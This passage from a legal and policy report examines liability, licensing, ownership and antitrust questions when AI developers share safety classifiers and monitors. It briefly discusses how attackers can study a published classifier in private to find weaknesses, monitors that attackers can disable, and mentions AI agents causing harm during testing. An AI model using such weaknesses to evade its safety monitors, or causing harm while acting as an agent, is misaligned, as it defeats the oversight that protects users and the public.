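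| Free, from a company that sells AI services | Only if the release is commercial | Yes | Possibly, if A is liable and the licence doesn't prevent it |
| Sold with support | Yes | Yes | Yes, subject to national law and the contract |

B is liable in every row, and it would also be liable for a defective classifier it built itself. European law therefore gives B little reason to build its own, but may give it a reason to prefer a paid classifier, since A would then share the liability.

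### When a free release is commercial

The second row depends on a phrase that the Directive does not define. Supplying software for a price is clearly commercial, and so is supplying it in return for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. Supplying a product for free can also be commercial. The preamble gives the example of products handed out in a sponsoring campaign. Similarly, a company might well publish a free classifier to attract developers to its paid models.

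*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) considers a similar case from the viewpoint of a small Austrian software maker. Januschewsky is not sure, but does not expect the exemption to cover a free tool on a company's website, because the business context seems to outweigh the lack of a charge. The notes to the German bill mostly repeat the preamble and don't settle the question either.

A has a reasonable argument. heise's *EU directive* likens the exemption to the one in the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products. That Act's more detailed preamble treats free software as non-commercial if its manufacturer does not monetise it, but supplying a platform through which the manufacturer sells other services can count as commercial. If courts borrow this test, a classifier that works with any model has a good chance of exemption, while one that works only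 with A's paid service has a poor chance.

A must also show that its classifier is open-source software. The preamble describes this as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone can freely use, change and redistribute. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers inside it) but keeps the training data and training code private, or attaches a usage policy, as OpenAI did, a victim's lawyer could argue that the model doesn't fit that description.

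### Who bears the loss after the victim is paid

Suppose a court awards victims €10 million and B pays all of it. Article 14 lets B seek a contribution from any other company that is liable under Article 8, and national law determines the amount. If the court holds A responsible for 60% of the loss, B could recover €6 million from A. If A is an exempt nonprofit, B cannot recover anything from it under Article 14.

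B can also waive this right in advance under Article 12(2) if the supplier of the software component is a small enterprise, which under EU rules means fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in yearly turnover or assets. The supplier must include the staff, turnover and assets of linked companies, so a small subsidiary of a large AI developer wouldn't qualify. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) notes that the German and Slovak drafts left this provision out. Germany explained that its contract law already allows such agreements.

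For larger suppliers, the effect of a waiver depends on national law. Section 8 of Apache 2.0 could work as a waiver because it excludes damages under any legal theory and Article 15 protects only the injured person. B might argue that it is seeking a contribution to a shared debt rather than damages. A and B could avoid this dispute by agreeing on recourse in a separate contract.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

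Each member state must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, but many will miss the deadline. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by late summer Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had draft laws and seven had taken only initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that it keeps the open-source exemption. Austria published a draft in late October, but the government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

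A directive generally gives people no rights against a private company until their country adopts it into national law. If the country misses the deadline, the victim would have to rely on its existing law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. She might therefore have a much easier case over the same classifier in Germany than in Spain.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

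The Directive sets out who pays after an injury, while the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires companies to prevent security problems. The Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, including the online services that a product needs to work. It would normally cover an app that runs B's chatbot, but it may not cover a chatbot that customers reach only through a website.

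The Act creates a category for organisations, such as foundations, that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use. Article 24 requires these "open-source software stewards" to have a documented security policy, encourage developers to report vulnerabilities, and cooperate with the authorities. Stewards also have limited duties to report exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents. They don't have to carry out the full risk assessment and conformity procedure required of manufacturers, and the authorities cannot fine them. A manufacturer that breaks the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

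Most of the duties fall on the company that builds free code into its product. Article 13(5) requires it to exercise due diligence so that other people's components, including free and non-commercial ones, don't compromise the product's security. B could check whether the component receives regular security updates, look it up in vulnerability databases and run its own tests. If B finds a vulnerability, Article 13(6) requires it to tell the maintainer, fix the problem in its own product and, where appropriate, share the fix. These reports and fixes could help a small foundation a lot if several large companies depend on its monitor.

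Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. The main duties, including due diligence, start on 11 December 2027. The Act applies directly, so countries don't need to write it into national law as they do the Directive, though they must appoint authorities to enforce it.

The Act is about cybersecurity, so it fits some safety components better than others. A monitor that an attacker can switch off or use to steal employees' passwords plainly has a vulnerability. A classifier that fails to recognise a question about nerve agents is unsafe, but that failure isn't obviously a vulnerability. B could do everything the Act requires and still not know how many harmful requests A's classifier misses.

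*The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) points out that breaking mandatory safety requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act or the AI Act leads to a presumption of defectiveness under the Product Liability Directive. The requirement must be intended to protect against the kind of harm that occurred. Proving a breach of security rules would therefore help a claimant whose private files an attacker destroyed more than one who was poisoned.

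### Written agreements under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts its strictest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or marks exams. Under Article 25(4), the provider of such a system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies a component for it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

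A useful agreement for A's classifier would list the languages A tested and the error rates it found, much as an avionics supplier lists its assumptions. The Act does not require the agreement to say who pays if the classifier fails. B's general-purpose chatbot is usually not high-risk in itself, but a company might build a recruitment tool on it. That company would need information from B, and perhaps from A, whose classifier it may not know about.

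Article 25(4) exempts suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence. Unlike the exemption in the product liability Directive, it applies whether or not the supplier is acting commercially, but it doesn't cover general-purpose AI models. A small classifier that can only output "safe" or "unsafe" is clearly not a general-purpose model. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are harder to classify, because OpenAI made them by further training general-purpose models that can write essays and computer code. If they still count as general-purpose, the exemption doesn't apply.

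These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that year the Parliament and Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. For now, B can't use Article 25(4) to make A hand over its test results.

### Borrowing another developer's evaluations

Since August 2025, the AI Act has applied separate rules to the most capable general-purpose models. Providers must evaluate such models and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

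The Code gives providers considerable freedom to share tools. A provider must run evaluations that are at least state of the art, but it can use a harness someone else wrote. It can also use published research and incident data when it analyses a risk. However, it can't present scores from another developer's model as an evaluation of its own. It must test its own model thoroughly enough to show what a determined attacker could get from it.

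A provider can skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code normally requires if its new model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on relevant quick tests and has no known differences that would increase the risk. The reference model must already have been through the Code's process, and the provider must know a good deal about its design, capabilities and safeguards. Developers know this about their own earlier models but rarely about a competitor's, so in practice the exemption encourages them to reuse their own evidence.

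Borrowing a tool doesn't transfer responsibility for the risk either. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), by the European Commission's digital policy department, DG CNECT, explains that each provider must assign its own people to oversee, own, monitor and check systemic risks. B could hire A to run the tests, but someone at B would still be responsible for the result.

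### Whether the rules deter open release

The case that European law discourages free releases is strongest for companies. A company that publishes a classifier could face unlimited strict liability to strangers, which no disclaimer can remove. In the earlier American example, covering all of B's possible loss cost A an average of $5 million a year for each adopter. A supplier can recover such a cost through its price only if it charges for the classifier. Because the meaning of "commercial activity" is unclear, a cautious legal department may advise against publishing even if a court would have found the release exempt.

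Supporters of the rules reply that somebody has to pay for the injury, and that it should be a company that profits from the product. This argument is good where A is a nonprofit, because B earns the money, can test the classifier on its own traffic and pays the victim. It is less convincing where A is a company that gains only goodwill from a free release. In an October 2026 debate on further AI liability rules, a Green member of the European Parliament said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The comparison suits B's paid chatbot better than a classifier that A gives to its competitors.

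There is little sign so far that the Directive deters companies from publishing safety components. OpenAI, Anthropic, Uber and Perplexity have all published some since the EU adopted it in October 2024. This is weak evidence, because the old rules still cover anything released before 9 December 2026. A slowdown in 2027 would be stronger evidence of deterrence, especially if companies stopped publishing classifiers but kept publishing harnesses, which rarely injure anyone directly.

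The European Commission has withdrawn its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, but more rules may follow. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation after incidents involving AI agents, including harm during testing. Such a law could make developers more careful about using each other's sandboxes.

A company that worries about the current rules can give its classifier to an independent nonprofit and keep contributing code. Under the Directive's preamble, contributing to free software does not amount to putting it on the market. Anthropic has handed development of Petri to a nonprofit, though not necessarily for this reason. The arrangement would keep the classifier free and probably protect the company from strict liability, as long as the nonprofit doesn't sell it. But injured people would have one fewer wealthy defendant to sue,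 as they would under a legal shield for suppliers.

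## Ownership, secrecy and the preference for in-house tools

Before A can give its classifier to a nonprofit or to B, A needs the right to hand over every part. Different laws protect different parts, and A may not own them all.

### What A can own

| Part of A's classifier | Main protection | What B needs |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Copyright, and possibly patents | A licence that covers both |
| Weights | Trade secret until A publishes them; copyright is uncertain | A licence or a confidentiality agreement |
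| Training examples | Copyright, contracts and privacy law | Permission from A, and sometimes from other people |
| Written harm policy | Copyright in the wording | Permission to copy it, or its own wording |
| Threshold settings | Trade secret | Nothing, since B must choose its own |
| Logs | Privacy law, customer contracts and trade secret | Usually just the error rates |

Copyright protects the wording of A's code and harm policy but not the ideas in them, so B could read the policy and write the same rules in its own words. If A's engineers copied some of the code from the internet, somebody else may own that part. *License Risks from Ad Hoc Reuse of Code from the Internet* points out that such copying creates legal and economic risks for employers.

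A patent protects an invention, such as a new way of training classifiers. B can infringe A's patent without ever having seen A's work, so building in-house does not remove the risk. Adopting A's classifier may even be safer, because Apache 2.0 includes a licence to contributors' own patents on what they contributed. OpenAI advertises gpt-oss-safeguard as free of "patent risk", but that claim is a bit too strong because OpenAI can't license other parties' patents.

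It is less clear who, if anyone, owns the weights. American copyright law requires a human author, and a training program sets the weights automatically. If copyright doesn't protect them, A's licence binds only people who accepted it as a contract. Someone who got a copy elsewhere might be free to use it.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Publishing the information ends its protection as a trade secret. Developer A could instead show developer B its classifier under a confidentiality agreement, but if B's engineers study the classifier, reject it and later build something similar, A could accuse B of stealing its secrets. B's lawyers may therefore prefer that the engineers never see it. This is a good legal reason to build in-house, though it doesn't apply to a classifier that A has published.

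### Who owns B's improvements

Suppose B retrains A's classifier to recognise harmful requests in Hindi. Under Apache 2.0, B can keep its changes private. If it submits them to A's project, they come under Apache 2.0 too, unless B states otherwise. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) also gives adopters ownership of their modifications. Under either licence, B therefore has little reason to fear losing its improvements.

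Disputes are more likely if engineers from A and B develop an improvement together without agreeing who owns it. Under American law, each co-owner of a patent can use the invention and license it to others without asking the other owners or sharing the money. Each co-owner of a copyright can also use the work and grant non-exclusive licences, but must share the profits from licensing. For example, A and B might own equal shares of an improvement that B licenses to Developer C for $2 million. B would keep all the money if the improvement is a patented method, but would owe A $1 million if it is copyrighted code.

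One co-owner of a copyright can sue an infringer alone, but all the co-owners of a patent normally have to join the case. In *Ethicon v. U.S. Surgical* (1998), a technician had contributed to two of the 55 claims in a patent on a surgical instrument. The defendant, U.S. Surgical, bought a licence from him. The court held that he co-owned the entire patent, and the case was dismissed because he would not join it. A and B can avoid such surprises by signing a contract, preferably before their engineers start work.

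### The trouble with training data

Examples that teach a classifier to recognise requests for weapons can be dangerous themselves, especially if they include correct answers. Sharing them may also be illegal. American export controls, for instance, can treat giving certain technical information to a foreign colleague as an export. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard without additional biological or cybersecurity data, which let it rely on its earlier study of the worst that people might do with the underlying gpt-oss models. But this leaves B with models that had no extra training in the areas where it may most need help.

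A could help B without handing over the examples. B could send its classifier to A, or to a government institute both trust, and get back the error rates. This resembles source-code escrow in aviation.

Harmful requests from users are probably the most realistic examples, but the conversations they come from may reveal an illness or an employer's plans, and removing names often isn't enough to make them anonymous. European data protection law generally limits A to uses compatible with its original purpose for collecting the data. A customer who accepted screening for misuse may not have expected a competitor to read the conversation. B has the same problem if it wants to help A improve the classifier, because the most useful thing it could send is a list of harmful requests that the classifier missed.

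Publishing a model's weights without its training data is a partial solution. Meta trained Llama 4 partly on people's interactions with its assistant, Meta AI, according to ConductAtlas, but released the weights without the conversations. Models sometimes memorise pieces of their training text, so a supplier should check for this before releasing the weights. A classifier that can output only "safe" or "unsafe" can reveal little of that text in its output.

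Developers also use one model to write training examples for another. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing products. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 made an exception for classifiers, but only if the customer did not distribute or sell them to others. This directly favoured in-house tools, because a developer could train a classifier on OpenAI's outputs for its own use but could not give it to another developer.

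Meta's Llama 3 licence similarly barred people from using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has allowed this if they credit Llama. Under the Llama 4 licence, anyone who distributes a model trained on the outputs must put "Llama" at the start of its name, so a rival would probably rather write its own training examples.

### The terms of gpt-oss-safeguard and Llama Guard

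According to NVIDIA's model page, Meta releases Llama Guard 4, its classifier for text and images, under the Llama 4 licence. That licence is much more restrictive than the one for gpt-oss-safeguard, although both suppliers disclaim warranties.

| Subject | gpt-oss-safeguard | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Very large companies | Same terms as everyone else | Need Meta's permission if they had over 700 million monthly users just before Llama 4's release |
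| Companies based in the EU | Same terms as everyone else | Apparently no right to use it |
| Credit | Keep the legal notices | Keep the notice and display "Built with Llama" |
| B claims infringement of its own rights | B loses its patent licence if it claims that the software infringes a patent | B loses the whole licence if it claims that Llama 4 or its outputs infringe any of its rights |
| A third party sues the supplier over B's use | B owes nothing unless it sold its own warranty | B covers Meta's losses |

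A company needs Meta's permission if its products and those of its affiliates together had more than 700 million users at the time of the release. Meta can refuse for any reason. Google would need permission, while Anthropic probably would not. A company that passed 700 million users after the release doesn't need to ask.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* denies companies based in the EU any rights in Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as natively multimodal, so a French developer such as Mistral apparently can't use it. Mistral could still use the text-only version of Llama Guard 3, which is licensed under Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024). But the Llama Guard 3 classifier did badly on records of AI agents using tools.

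The clause on lawsuits is a bigger problem for a safety component than for most software. If B sued anyone claiming that Llama 4's outputs infringe B's copyright, it would lose its licence and have to stop using the classifier. It would need a replacement ready before it could safely sue. The indemnity is also broad, with no exception for a flaw that Meta knew about and hid.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Usage Policy* for its gpt-oss models requires only that adopters obey applicable law. Ownership is therefore an obstacle to adopting Llama Guard 4 for some companies, but hardly one to adopting gpt-oss-safeguard.

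### Whether publication helps attackers

If a developer publishes its classifier, attackers can experiment with it in private, whereas on its live service the developer can log their attempts and close their accounts. If several developers rely on the same classifier, attackers may be able to use one weakness against all of them. The security researcher Sandy Clark, quoted by IQT Labs, similarly says that the more software relies on other people's code, "the smaller the amount of study required by an attacker".

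Security engineers often reply that a system should stay safe even when attackers know how it works, a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs stated for military ciphers in 1883. The principle applies only partly to classifiers. The owner of a cipher can quickly change its secret key, but A might have to retrain its classifier and get every adopter to install the new version.

A better reply is that outsiders find weaknesses the supplier missed. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard with ROOST, a nonprofit that supports open safety tools. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that everyone should be able to study, modify and reuse such tools. Abdullahi and colleagues later showed that the larger model can perform poorly when classifying text in African languages, which OpenAI had not reported. Attackers can read this result too,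 but without it B might have relied on the model to classify Yoruba text.

Outside testing makes the classifier safer only if someone fixes the flaws testers find and adopters install the fixes. A could reasonably publish a detector of abusive comments but keep its biological-weapons classifier private, since a successful attack on the weapons classifier could do far more harm.

However, the security argument is against publishing a classifier, and A can instead give B a copy in confidence. Each extra copy makes a leak more likely, but B would have a strong interest in protecting a classifier it relies on.

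### Commercial advantage and release schedules

A good classifier can win customers. A chatbot that blocks requests for help with weapons but answers legitimate biology questions is more attractive to laboratories than one that blocks both. A developer may therefore prefer to keep its best classifier to itself, even if no law prevents it from sharing.

OpenAI has kept some of its own safety work private. ROOST described gpt-oss-safeguard as a core component of OpenAI's safety systems, but OpenAI has not published Safety Reasoner, the tool behind its own products. In March 2026, OpenAI also released written policies for protecting teenagers, covering six subjects such as graphic violence and dangerous challenges. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) explains that even experienced teams struggle to turn general safety goals into precise rules, and that the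 published policies do not reflect the full extent of OpenAI's internal policies or safeguards. OpenAI doesn't explain why. It may want to protect a commercial advantage or keep attackers from studying the rest, or the other rules may not suit anyone else's products.

An in-house classifier also gives B more control over when it can release a model. OpenAI often launches a model under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in practice. Safety Reasoner lets it make these changes faster than retraining a classifier would. If B relied on A's classifier, it might have to wait for A to support a new input format, or tell a competitor about an unreleased model to get that support in time. A would probably give its own launches priority. Apollo adopted Inspect despite similar worries, but AISI, which wrote Inspect, doesn't sell a competing product.

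### "Not invented here"

Engineers sometimes reject a good idea because it came from outside, a habit known as "not invented here". The classic study, *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (Katz and Allen, 1980), examined 50 project groups at the research site of a large American company. Katz and Allen published it in a journal as *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982). On one random day a week for 15 weeks, the site's professionals listed everyone they had talked to about work. Nine managers rated the groups they knew on a seven-point scale.

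Groups whose members had worked on the project for an average of less than 1.5 years scored 4.29. Groups averaging between 1.5 and five years scored between 4.82 and 4.89, and those averaging five years or more scored 4.07. Among the 30 groups averaging at least 2.5 years, longer-serving groups also had less contact with professionals outside the company (a correlation of −0.32).

Katz and Allen took this as strong support for the "not invented here" effect, but they did not record whether any group had rejected an outside idea. Contact with outside professionals also did not explain the decline in performance among development groups, whose work is the most similar to building a classifier. In the 12 longer-serving development groups, the correlation between tenure and performance was −0.39. It was −0.42 after adjusting for that contact, but only −0.20 after adjusting for contact with other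 divisions of the company, such as marketing.

Later research gives less reason to blame long-serving teams. *Team tenure and team performance* (Gonzalez-Mulé, Cockburn and colleagues, 2020) combined 169 studies and found that teams with longer tenure performed better. Performance could still decline after five years, but probably few safety teams at AI developers have worked together that long.

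The source of an idea may matter more than the age of the team. Hussinger and Wastyn's *In Search for the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome* analyzes a survey of 905 German manufacturers, 90 of which had delayed, cancelled or not started innovation projects because of internal resistance. Using outside knowledge had no significant effect on resistance overall, but using competitors' knowledge made resistance 35% more likely, mainly among the most profitable third of firms. Knowledge from suppliers, customers or universities did not increase it.

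This fits B, a successful company considering a competitor's classifier, and suggests that B's engineers might accept the same classifier more readily from a university. But the survey did not cover what employees were resisting, so they may have been resisting something other than the competitor's knowledge.

Hannen, Antons and colleagues describe a more direct case in *Containing the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome in external knowledge absorption and open innovation*. A German engineering association invited outsiders to solve six technical problems that its members had failed to solve. It received nearly 20 proposals for each problem, many of them feasible, but its members adopted none.

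Hannen and colleagues also surveyed professionals about 565 projects with outside partners. People with a lower opinion of their partner's information used less of it (a correlation of −0.37) and reported less successful projects (−0.28). The survey measured this opinion by asking whether the information was relevant, trustworthy and of high quality. Hannen and colleagues treat a low opinion as a bias, but some partners probably did supply bad information.

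There seems to be no comparable study of AI developers. xAI's use of Petri shows that engineers can accept a rival's code, at least for a harness. Managers can also encourage engineers to accept outside work. Huawei, for example, links its engineers' appraisals to the results of collaboration with outsiders, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Beating ‘Not Invented Here’ Syndrome*.

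### Telling a legal obstacle from a convenient reason

If the law prevents B from adopting a classifier, B's lawyers should be able to name the right involved, its owner and the permission that would solve the problem. Google could name all three for Llama Guard 4. The objection should also apply only to the parts that the right covers. Privacy law may stop A from sharing its logs, but it doesn't stop A from sharing its harm policy. If A cites privacy to withhold both, it probably has another reason.

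A stronger test is to remove the legal obstacle and see whether developers adopt the component. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-safeguard comes close to such a test, because the model is free and has a permissive licence. B can download it without negotiating with OpenAI, so even lawyers worried about antitrust have little to object to. Yet no leading developer is known to rely on it. Some may use it without saying so, and others may fear liability if it fails, but ownership is a poor explanation for the lack of known adoption.

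Developers themselves mostly give practical reasons. OpenAI does not list ownership among the limitations of its models, and Apollo does not include it among its worries about Inspect. This is limited evidence, because companies rarely publish legal advice and both organisations were explaining a decision to share or adopt. Developers that decided against a rival's component have said much less. Their internal records would be more informative, especially if they showed whether lawyers objected before or after engineers had decided to build their own.

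## When antitrust law restricts cooperation on safety

Even after A and B have agreed who owns the classifier and who pays if it fails, their lawyers may object that the two companies are competitors. Antitrust law limits the agreements competitors can make, and a good motive is often no excuse. Sharing a component is usually lawful in itself, but A and B could create legal risk by attaching other promises to it, such as a promise not to use anything better.

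### How American courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They also require an agreement. If one developer decides by itself to delay a model, it hasn't broken section 1, even if another later does the same for its own reasons.

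Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by pointing to good intentions or results. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output usually fall into this group. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, as Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or making products worse. The companies can answer that it also benefits competition, perhaps by creating a product that none of them could have made alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

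The Justice Department can prosecute per se violations as crimes, and managers can go to prison for up to ten years. Customers can also sue for three times their losses. Suppose an illegal agreement between A and B reduced the value of a subscription by $1 a month for 10 million customers. The customers would lose $120 million a year, and A and B would owe them $360 million for each year. The customers could collect all of it from B, and B could not make A pay a share. The Supreme Court ruled in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that federal antitrust law gives companies no such right against each other.

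### Why safety is a weak defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers once had an ethics rule that stopped its members from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society replied that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true and called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so a company can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition is harmful.

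The ruling still permits much safety work. A and B can argue that they pooled their test cases and built a classifier that catches more harmful requests than one either could have built alone. The rule of reason allows this argument because it is an ordinary claim about a better product. They can't, however, defend an agreement to compete less by arguing that competition makes developers careless.

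Cases are difficult when the benefit goes to people who aren't customers. Someone whom a classifier saves from a biological attack may never have bought anything from A or B. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient because the risks from advanced AI fall largely on outsiders. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, doubts that agencies are allowed to weigh harm to competition against other kinds of benefit, and cites the engineers' case. But A and B need this defence only if their agreement harms competition, which sharing a classifier rarely does.

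### Six forms of cooperation, from least to most risky

| What A and B do | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes its classifier and B downloads it | Very low | A acts alone and B stays free to use anything else |
| A licenses its classifier to B | Low | B gains an option, unless the licence stops it from building or buying another |
| They develop a classifier together | Low to moderate | One project may replace two, and the engineers may learn each other's plans |
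| They agree on safety thresholds, such as error rates | Moderate | A minimum leaves room to do better, but an exact figure doesn't |
| They agree to use nothing stronger than the shared classifier | High | They stop competing on safety |
| They coordinate release dates | Very high | They limit output, which courts usually condemn per se |

The ranking depends on the details, especially in the middle. Suppose developers A and B agree that each will catch at least 95% of requests for help with biological weapons. Either can still catch 99% and advertise it. If they also agree on a list of biology questions that neither will answer, a legitimate researcher whom A turns away can no longer go to B. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to both agreements, but A and B would find the list harder to justify.

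One way to find the boundary is to ask whether A and B could still share the classifier successfully if a promise were removed from the contract. Sharing may depend on B's promise to keep the classifier secret, because A might not share it otherwise. It doesn't depend on B's promise not to launch a model before A does, because the classifier would work just as well without that promise. Courts ask a similar question when they decide whether a restriction is reasonably necessary to a lawful joint project. If A and B remain free to build something better, buy from someone else, set their own prices and choose their own launch dates, they are sharing a component. They begin to restrain each other when they give up one of these freedoms and the sharing doesn't require it.

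Exchanging information can create antitrust risk even if neither developer promises anything. B may have to tell A about an unreleased model so that A can adapt the classifier to it. Felstead (2025) warns that exchanging projected release dates or pricing plans can weaken competition, so the model's launch date is much more sensitive than the classifier's error rates. B could give details about the model only to A's classifier engineers, who would agree not to pass them on to A's product teams. Better still, A could give B the tools to adapt the classifier on its own.

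A and B should also be careful about whom they leave out. If the largest developers jointly own the only good classifier and refuse to license it to start-ups, the start-ups may claim that the group is boycotting them. Licensing the classifier to everyone on the same terms avoids most of this risk.

### Car makers and Californian smog

American car makers spent more than a decade in what looked like responsible cooperation on pollution before the government sued them. In the early 1950s, scientists traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust. The companies set up a joint research programme through their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, and in 1955 they agreed to license each other's patents on pollution equipment without royalties.

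In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that the companies had agreed to install pollution equipment only on a date that suited all of them. According to the department, they could have fitted a device for capturing engine fumes to 1962 models nationwide but agreed to wait until 1963. They then allegedly agreed to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964, California approved four exhaust devices from independent manufacturers, and the car makers then found that they could fit their own to the 1966 models.

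The royalty-free licences gave each company less reason to pay for research. If Ford had invented a better device, its rivals could have used it for free. The alleged agreement on dates removed another incentive, because no company could have gained customers by fitting a device early.

The case never went to trial because in October 1969 a federal court in Los Angeles approved a consent decree, which is a court-enforceable settlement. The companies admitted no wrongdoing, but they promised not to agree with each other to delay pollution-control equipment. They also had to license the patents they had shared with each other, royalty-free, to anyone who asked. The decree barred them from exchanging confidential information about the equipment, and from making joint statements to regulators about emission standards unless the regulators allowed it.

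No court decided whether the companies had broken the law, so the case is a warning rather than a binding precedent. It also shows that a settlement can restrict useful as well as harmful cooperation. After this one, engineers with a good idea for a cleaner engine could no longer discuss it in confidence with a rival.

A and B could enter a similar arrangement without meaning to. Suppose both use the same classifier and A improves it to catch more attacks. They might agree to switch on the improvement on the same day, so that attackers can't study it at one company before the other has it. A delay of a few days might be defensible, but a standing rule that neither company upgrades until both are ready would closely resemble what the Justice Department alleged in 1969.

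### The European decision on diesel cars

On 8 July 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group a total of €875 million for limiting competition over cleaner diesel engines. The engines inject a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust, where it turns harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Injecting more AdBlue generally cleans the exhaust better, but the car needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills, which drivers dislike.

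Engineers from Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche met regularly between 2009 and 2014 to discuss the system. They agreed on the sizes of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue an average car would use. The Commission found that the companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but had avoided competing to do so, which meant each knew that its rivals wouldn't sell a much cleaner car.

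BMW's fine was about €373 million and Volkswagen's about €502 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not find that the companies had conspired to cheat emissions tests. It reduced the fines by 20% because this was its first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, without any price-fixing.

The Commission punished the companies for an understanding about how well to clean exhaust, but it also told them which parts of their cooperation raised no competition concerns. They could standardise the opening through which drivers fill the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for the liquid, and jointly develop a software platform that doses AdBlue and so controls the cleaning.

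This is probably the closest thing to official guidance on A's and B's problem. Like the dosing software, a jointly developed classifier gives each company a better way to reduce harm while leaving it free to decide how much to prevent. An agreement not to use a stronger classifier would resemble the understanding about AdBlue. But the companies settled, so no court tested the Commission's reasoning, and American courts don't have to follow it. The Commission was also commenting on a particular project and might object to a different software platform, such as one that fixed the same dose for every car.

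The EU exempts many joint research agreements between competitors from its ban on restrictive agreements if the companies' combined market share is at most 25%. Companies lose the exemption if they agree not to do their own research in the same field after the joint project ends.

### When members misuse a standards body

A and B might ask an independent body to write a standard for classifiers or decide which ones are good enough. This doesn't remove the antitrust risk if competitors control the body's decisions.

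Hydrolevel, a small American company, made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. In 1971 it won a customer from McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller also helped run the committee that interpreted boiler safety rules for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He and the committee's chairman helped draft a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's, which waited briefly before cutting off the fuel. The chairman then wrote most of the society's reply, which implied that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the reply to customers, and Hydrolevel's business collapsed.

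The society said it had not known of the scheme and had gained nothing from it. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held it liable anyway, because the two men had appeared to act on its behalf. The Court reasoned that a society facing liability would take more care to stop its volunteers from abusing their positions.

Indian Head, the plaintiff in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), made plastic pipes for electrical wiring. It wanted the National Fire Protection Association to approve them in its electrical code, which many American states and cities adopt as law. Makers of steel pipes feared the competition, so they recruited 230 people, paid for them to join the association and attend its annual meeting, and told them how to vote. The members rejected plastic pipes by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers had not broken the association's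 rules, but the Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against Allied Tube, the largest of them. It rejected the argument that they were merely lobbying for a law, which antitrust law generally permits.

Safety was the official reason in both cases. A developer that sells a competing monitor could just as easily persuade a committee that a start-up's monitor is dangerous. The body can reduce this risk by keeping competitors out of decisions about particular products, publishing its test results and letting applicants appeal. These precautions also protect the body's money, since under *Hydrolevel* it can be liable for what its volunteers do.

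### The protection that companies already have

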